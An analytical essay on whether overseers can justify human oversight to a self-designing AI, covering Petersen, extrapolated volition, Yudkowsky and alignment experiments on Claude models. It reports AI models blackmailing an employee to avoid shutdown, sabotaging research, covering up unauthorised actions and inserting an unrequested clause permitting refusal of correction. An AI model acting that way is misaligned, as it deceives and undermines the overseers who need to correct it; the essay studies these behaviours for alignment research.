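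It is harder to settle whether moral knowledge would change the system's behaviour. In a 2010 essay on the intelligence explosion, the philosopher David Chalmers contrasted two views, one associated with Kant and the other with Hume. On the Kantian view, being fully rational includes having moral aims, so a system might become more moral as it became more intelligent. On the Humean view, people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but not what to want. A skilled con man, for example, may understand that fraud is wrong and how much it hurts his victims, and still use what he knows about them to defraud them.

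Even if all three premises were true, humans would still have things to tell the system. If it is wrong to move a family off their farm against their will, the system has to find out whether they want to stay. Humans would also want to hear the system's reasons, since they couldn't otherwise tell a moral discovery from a moral mistake. They might also lose out if the system did what was right. If morality required maximising well-being, for example, the system might give a town's electricity to a digital mind that would benefit more from it.

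### Petersen's case for a "superethical" system

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a superintelligence might become ethical without anyone programming it to. He is replying to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* warned about an AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Petersen tries to rely mostly on claims that Bostrom accepts:

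1. Most goals are too complicated to program in advance.
2. So a superintelligence would have to learn what its final goals are, meaning the things it wants for their own sake.
3. It would learn them by looking for the most coherent overall set of goals and beliefs.
4. Coherence includes cooperating with its own future versions.
5. For software that can copy and rewrite itself, there is no sharp line between a future version of itself and a separate successor.
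6. There is no sharp line in the other direction either, so it would also take account of the goals of its predecessors, including its human designers.

Petersen thinks the system would then consider everyone's goals, since there is no sharp line between its designers and other people. He thinks ethical reasoning plausibly just is making one's own goals cohere with everyone else's.

Even "maximise paperclips" is too vague to program. It doesn't settle whether staples count, or whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or if nobody is left to use it. The system would have to work out the answers, but Petersen points out that to learn that a final goal is mistaken, it needs some standard for judging the goal, and that standard then seems to be its real final goal. His solution is that coherence is a standard but not a goal. When Scrooge comes to prefer warmth to money, he seems to have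 gained a better idea of what he wanted from life, rather than switched goals at random or found a better way of getting rich.

Petersen discusses cooperation with future versions using Hortense, a character the philosopher Sharon Street developed from an example of Derek Parfit's. Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified on the day and try to cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. Someone whose present and future selves conflict this much hardly counts as a single agent.

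The argument is weakest where it moves from successors to predecessors. A system has a reason to make its successors share its goals, because it already has those goals, but this gives it no reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. A doctor whose parents raised her to take over their shoe shop knows what they wanted and why, but she doesn't have to run it. Petersen can answer that his system hasn't yet settled on its goals. In that case, what its designers meant by "paperclip" is good evidence of what it is supposed to do. But once it had settled on something else, their intentions would only be a fact about its history.

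Petersen himself gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be superethical, because the argument needs several claims to be true together. Six independent claims, each 82% likely, would all be true about 30% of the time. He also allows an exception for goals simple enough to program exactly, such as making as many objects as possible of a certain alloy, shape and size. The search in the opening case may fall under this exception, since it only had to compare how quickly successors finished their projects.

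If Petersen is right, human reasons would still be needed. His system would learn its goals partly from what people intended, and their reasons would help it do so. If the overseers told it that they wanted projects finished quickly so that diseases could be cured sooner, it could infer that they wouldn't want it to save time by skipping the safety trials.

### Working out what humans would want

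A system might not need to hear people's reasons if it could work them out. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's theory that "right" means what you would decide if you knew more, could consider more arguments, and had more self-knowledge and self-control. For example, if a friend asks for orange juice and there is only lemonade in the fridge, you might bring her lemonade because you think she would ask for it if she knew there was no orange juice.

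The theory allows people to be wrong about their own values. If ancient Greeks had programmed an AI, they might have told it to promote glorious deaths in battle. An AI that worked out what they would want after learning and thinking more might have avoided that mistake. The theory also doesn't make murder right for someone who takes a pill that makes him want to murder. "Right" refers to what follows from the values he had before taking the pill, so he would now want something that isn't right.

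Arbital compares this to counting the grains of sand on a beach. Your brain doesn't determine how many there are, but an AI could tell you what number you would reach if you could count them all. Likewise, if a sufficiently intelligent and trustworthy AI told you that you would decide against eating cows after enough thought, you would have learned something about whether eating cows is right. But you would still need to hear the arguments to know why that verdict is right.

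The system would also have to decide which arguments count. Some things might change people's minds without giving them a reason. One example on Arbital is a spinning pattern of pixels that hacks a brain, and an extremely persuasive speech might do the same. The system would therefore need people's own standards for telling a good argument from a trick, and people might disagree about them. Like Conitzer's council of ant interpreters, it might also have to guess what people would want after they had changed so much that the question had no definite answer.

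It is also unclear whose volition to extrapolate. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) calls the choice between the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus and that of a median human "a pretty close call", and would probably pick Claude's. Someone who chose Claude's would be relying on the values its training gave it.

A system would extrapolate human volition only if it already cared about what humans wanted. Arbital accepts that a paperclip maximiser could know what was right and keep making paperclips without any mistake in its reasoning. So extrapolated volition might replace a long conversation with a system that already cared about humans' wishes, but it couldn't persuade a system that was indifferent to them.

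### Whether any argument would convince every mind

The case that justification to the system is impossible starts from the fact that arguments need a listener. *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky on the website Read the Sequences, makes roughly this argument:

1. A mind is a physical system, and what it does after hearing an argument depends on how it is built.
2. For any mind that accepts an argument, there could be a similar mind that rejects it.
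3. So no argument convinces every possible mind.
4. So even if humans have excellent reasons for their values, nothing guarantees that those reasons would convince the system.

Yudkowsky imagines a mind in which a transistor outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. In a copy of that mind, a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor under the transistor and sets the output to −3 volts. No argument, however good, can stop him. "Compulsion is not a property of arguments; it is a property of minds", he writes. An AI is its code, and there is no reasonable ghost inside the machine that could read the code and overrule the bad parts. People who expect a good enough argument to work on any AI are imagining such a ghost.

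This is a good reply to anyone who expects a self-designing AI to become good just because the arguments for goodness are sound. But even if no argument would convince every possible system, human reasons might still convince a particular one. To know whether they would, people have to know how that system is built.

Yudkowsky's argument applies to logic as well as morality. According to *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, an online post, there could be minds that reject modus ponens, the rule that lets you conclude B from "if A then B" and A. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise refuses to take this step. When Achilles adds a premise saying that the step is valid, the tortoise accepts it but still refuses to draw the conclusion, and the same thing happens with each premise he adds after that. Few people think this makes logic a matter of opinion. So the fact that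 some possible mind would reject an argument against cruelty doesn't show that cruelty is fine.

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky explains why humans can't avoid the problem by starting from nothing. He believes the sun will rise tomorrow because it always has, which assumes that the future will resemble the past. He believes that assumption because it has worked well so far, but this reason relies on the assumption itself. Yudkowsky thinks the chain of reasons forms a loop rather than ending in something that nobody may question. He uses his mind to check whether his mind is trustworthy because he has nothing else to check it with.

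People who agree about the evidence may still need something more to agree on a conclusion. Suppose you draw nine balls from an urn without replacing them, and get three red and six white. If you started out thinking that every proportion of red was equally likely, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If you knew that the urn originally held ten red balls and ten white ones, the chance is 7/11. Both calculations are correct, and you can't determine from the draws alone which starting point to use.

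If the system keeps asking why, the overseers will run out of new reasons. They want to prevent mistakes because mistakes hurt people, and they care about people being hurt because it is bad for them. After that, they may have nothing to add. The system couldn't fairly hold this against them, since it would run out of reasons too if they kept asking why it wanted projects to finish quickly.

### Whether shared reasoning extends to values

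One reply to Yudkowsky is that most of these strange minds would never achieve anything. He mentions minds that think something is less likely to happen the more often it has happened. Asked why they keep reasoning this way when it always fails, they answer that it has never worked before. Natural selection would quickly eliminate such minds. A self-designing AI that reasoned this way couldn't design a better successor, because each failed design would make it more confident in the next one like it.

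A commenter on *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* distinguishes arguments that would convince any mind, including a rock, from arguments that would convince any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind. There are none of the first kind, but there may be plenty of the second in physics, since any intelligent mind that looked at enough evidence would presumably accept something close to relativity. A self-designing AI would have to share this much with humans.

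A self-designing AI could be very good at engineering and still not share human values. If it reasoned badly about evidence, it would be worse at pursuing whatever it cares about, so it would have a reason to improve by its own standards. But it may lose nothing by those standards if it doesn't care about people. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the general claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't show that a harmful goal is likely, but it does mean that people can't infer good values from engineering skill.

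A moral realist might reply that a system that doesn't care about suffering is missing a fact, much as a creationist is missing a fact about the age of the Earth. Another commenter answers that the paperclip maximiser, nicknamed Clippy, "knows what is moral and what isn't. He just doesn't care." The realist could call Clippy irrational for this, perhaps rightly, but that wouldn't stop it from making paperclips.

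Petersen discusses Christine Korsgaard's attempt to derive values from reasoning alone. Following Kant, she argues that anyone with a consistent policy for acting is already committed to morality. Allan Gibbard objects that there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula, who plans, learns from experience and consistently tries to maximise suffering. If such a ruler is possible, shared standards of reasoning aren't enough to ensure shared values.

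Still, shared reasoning would let humans point out that the system had a fact wrong or that two of its goals conflicted. They could also appeal to its existing goals. Suppose its only goal is speed, and asking for approval takes one hour on each of 1,000 projects. If it never asked, it would make two serious mistakes that humans would have caught, each taking 600 hours to repair. Asking would take 1,000 hours and save 1,200, so even this system has a reason to ask.

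But if each repair took 400 hours, asking would save only 800 hours, and the system would have no reason to ask. The overseers would have as strong a reason as before to want it to ask, because one of those mistakes might destroy a hospital's records. An appeal to someone else's goals works only while the request serves those goals.

The overseers' reasons might count as a justification even if they had no effect on the system. The system might be able to assess them and agree that they show what humans ought to do by human standards, just as a burglar can admit that the house is yours and still rob it. The main difficulty is therefore that humans might justify themselves to such a system without it mattering.

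### Reasons given during training

All this assumes that the system already has its values when humans start talking to it, but during training it is still acquiring them. Training text that explains why people want to be able to stop an AI can help produce the values the finished system uses to judge that explanation.

After training, the same explanation has to appeal to what the system already cares about. The system may also resist changes to its values. Petersen quotes Bostrom's argument that almost any agent has a reason to protect its present goals, because its future self is more likely to achieve them if it still has them. So humans would have their best chance to influence the system's values before it had any to protect.

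*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Claude is the document's primary audience, and Anthropic uses it in training. An earlier constitution listed separate principles, but Anthropic now thinks that models need to understand why it wants them to behave in certain ways, so it has to explain its reasons as well as specify the behavior.

The constitution tries to explain any rules it sets, because Anthropic wants Claude to "understand and ideally agree with the reasoning behind them". Another reason is that rules imposed without explanation tend to generalise worse. Suppose Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this wouldn't help. Claude might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to,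 and then behave that way in other situations.

The constitution also gives a reason for human authority. During the current period of AI development, Claude should prioritize not undermining human oversight above even its broader ethical principles. Training is still imperfect, so any version of Claude might have harmful values or mistaken beliefs without knowing it, and humans need to be able to find and correct them. Anthropic argues that a good person in Claude's position would accept this.

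This is a good argument for a system that wants to be good and isn't sure that it is. It is much weaker for a system with a definite harmful goal, which doesn't want to be corrected. So the argument is least likely to convince the systems that most need oversight. Anthropic seems to recognise this problem, since it wants Claude to support oversight even when Claude is confident in its reasoning and someone has convinced it that ethics requires otherwise. Anthropic gives Claude reasons to accept oversight, but doesn't want oversight to depend on those reasons convincing Claude.

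### The "Teaching Claude Why" experiments

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether training on reasons works better than training on good behaviour alone. They put Claude models in fictional situations that tempted them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In one, a model learned that an employee called Kyle was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over the three kinds of situation.

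The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a very similar temptation, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. They then had the model write new examples under instructions to be open about its uncertainty and to object to unjust rules without breaking them, and removed these instructions before training. The assistant in the new examples also resisted temptation, but it more often discussed the ethics of the choice instead of just ignoring the bad option. Training on these examples reduced the rate to about 3%.

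A set of examples in which the AI faced no temptation produced an even better result for its size. In these examples, a user described their own ethical dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice.

| Training examples | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| AI resists them and discusses the ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
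| Larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | 1% |
| AI advises users on their dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Same advice without the final rewrite | about 3 million | 19% |

In the final rewrite, Claude compared each piece of advice with the relevant part of the constitution and improved the advice. Leaving out that step removed most of the benefit.

Without the advice training, models that chose to blackmail Kyle often called it an ethical grey area and then put their assigned goal first. The trained model considered blackmail but rejected it as manipulative. It concluded that the company had decided to shut it down through a legitimate process, and that a conflict with its own goals did not justify resisting. This is close to the justification that overseers would want a system to accept, although a model's stated reasons may not have driven its choice.

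In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The researchers think the stories helped partly because models had picked up expectations about AI from science fiction, where AIs often behave badly. The stories could also narrate a character's thoughts, and so include reasons as well as actions.

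These comparisons are good evidence that the content of the examples matters more than their number. They are weaker evidence that the reasons made the difference, because the better examples may also have been clearer or more thoughtful in other ways. One variant is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model was being persuaded. When the researchers put an instruction to "stop at nothing" before well-behaved answers during training, misbehaviour fell by more, even though that instruction is an argument for behaving badly.

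It is also unclear how far the results generalise. Training directly on situations like the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits, while the model trained on advice did better in a broader assessment. But even the later Claude Opus 4.5 still answered differently when asked what *Claude* thinks than when asked what *it* thinks. A model can apparently learn what Claude is supposed to believe without fully taking on those beliefs.

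Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Training on reasons may still be better than the alternatives, but it hasn't yet made models reliably act on those reasons.

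### Whether training on reasons justifies anything

Training a model on reasons for its values might cause it to hold those values without justifying them to it. A justification has to address someone who can assess it, but training adjusts the model's weights to make the text more likely, whether the reasons in it are good or bad. If well-written documents defending blackmail would have produced a model that endorsed blackmail, the model's acceptance of the constitution is no evidence that the constitution is right.

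But children also acquire their values before they can assess them. When parents explain why hitting is wrong, they partly shape the standards the child will later use to judge the explanation. Most people still think the child can grow up to have her own good reasons for not hitting people, because as an adult she can reconsider the explanation and reject it if it was bad. The explanation then becomes a justification, if she can really assess it.

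By that standard, people would have to find out what a finished model can reject. According to an online guide also titled *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic showed several models the whole constitution and asked each one 25 times whether it endorsed the document. Claude Mythos Preview said yes in its opening sentence all 25 times. This alone proves little, and Anthropic's other questions, about what the models would change and which provision was weakest, were more useful.

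A better test would be to insert some bad arguments into the constitution and see whether the model objected to them. If it rejected the bad arguments, including those its training had favoured, and kept the good ones, it would be assessing the reasons to some extent.

### Whether the values would survive redesign

If the system did come to accept human reasons for oversight, it would have a reason to pass them on, since agents generally want their successors to share their goals. Reasons might also survive a change of design better than rules alone. For example, a rule to ask before deleting files wouldn't help a successor that runs a chemical plant. But if the successor understood that the rule was meant to let people prevent harm they can't undo, it could also ask before opening a valve.

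The drawback is that a system that holds a value for a reason can drop the value when the reason no longer applies. Anthropic bases its case for oversight on the flaws of current training and presents that oversight as suited to the current period. After several redesigns, a successor might decide that its training no longer had those flaws and that the period was over. It might be right, but humans might have no independent way to tell.

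Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. But they used only tasks meant to make the model less harmful, so the later training pushed in the same direction. A self-designing system would choose what its successors read, and if it also rewarded them for speed, it would push them in a different direction. Even small losses could then add up over many generations.

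An AI asked to write that material might add something the user didn't ask for. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to write documents that would train a model to accept correction even in extreme cases. Claude added a clause allowing a model to refuse to carry out a change it found abhorrent. When Lundqvist asked about it, Claude agreed that the request hadn't included the clause and said its notes recorded no reason for it. This is one user's anecdote, and the clause may have been an innocent mistake, but it would have changed what another model learned about obeying humans.

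The overseers could guard against this by reading the training text themselves. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about four working weeks to read the 3 million tokens of advice that worked so well on Claude, and about two years to read the 85 million tokens that gave a similar result. So the overseers might agree to drop half the examples of stopping for approval if the system rewrote the rest to explain why its successor should ask, and gave them time to read every one.
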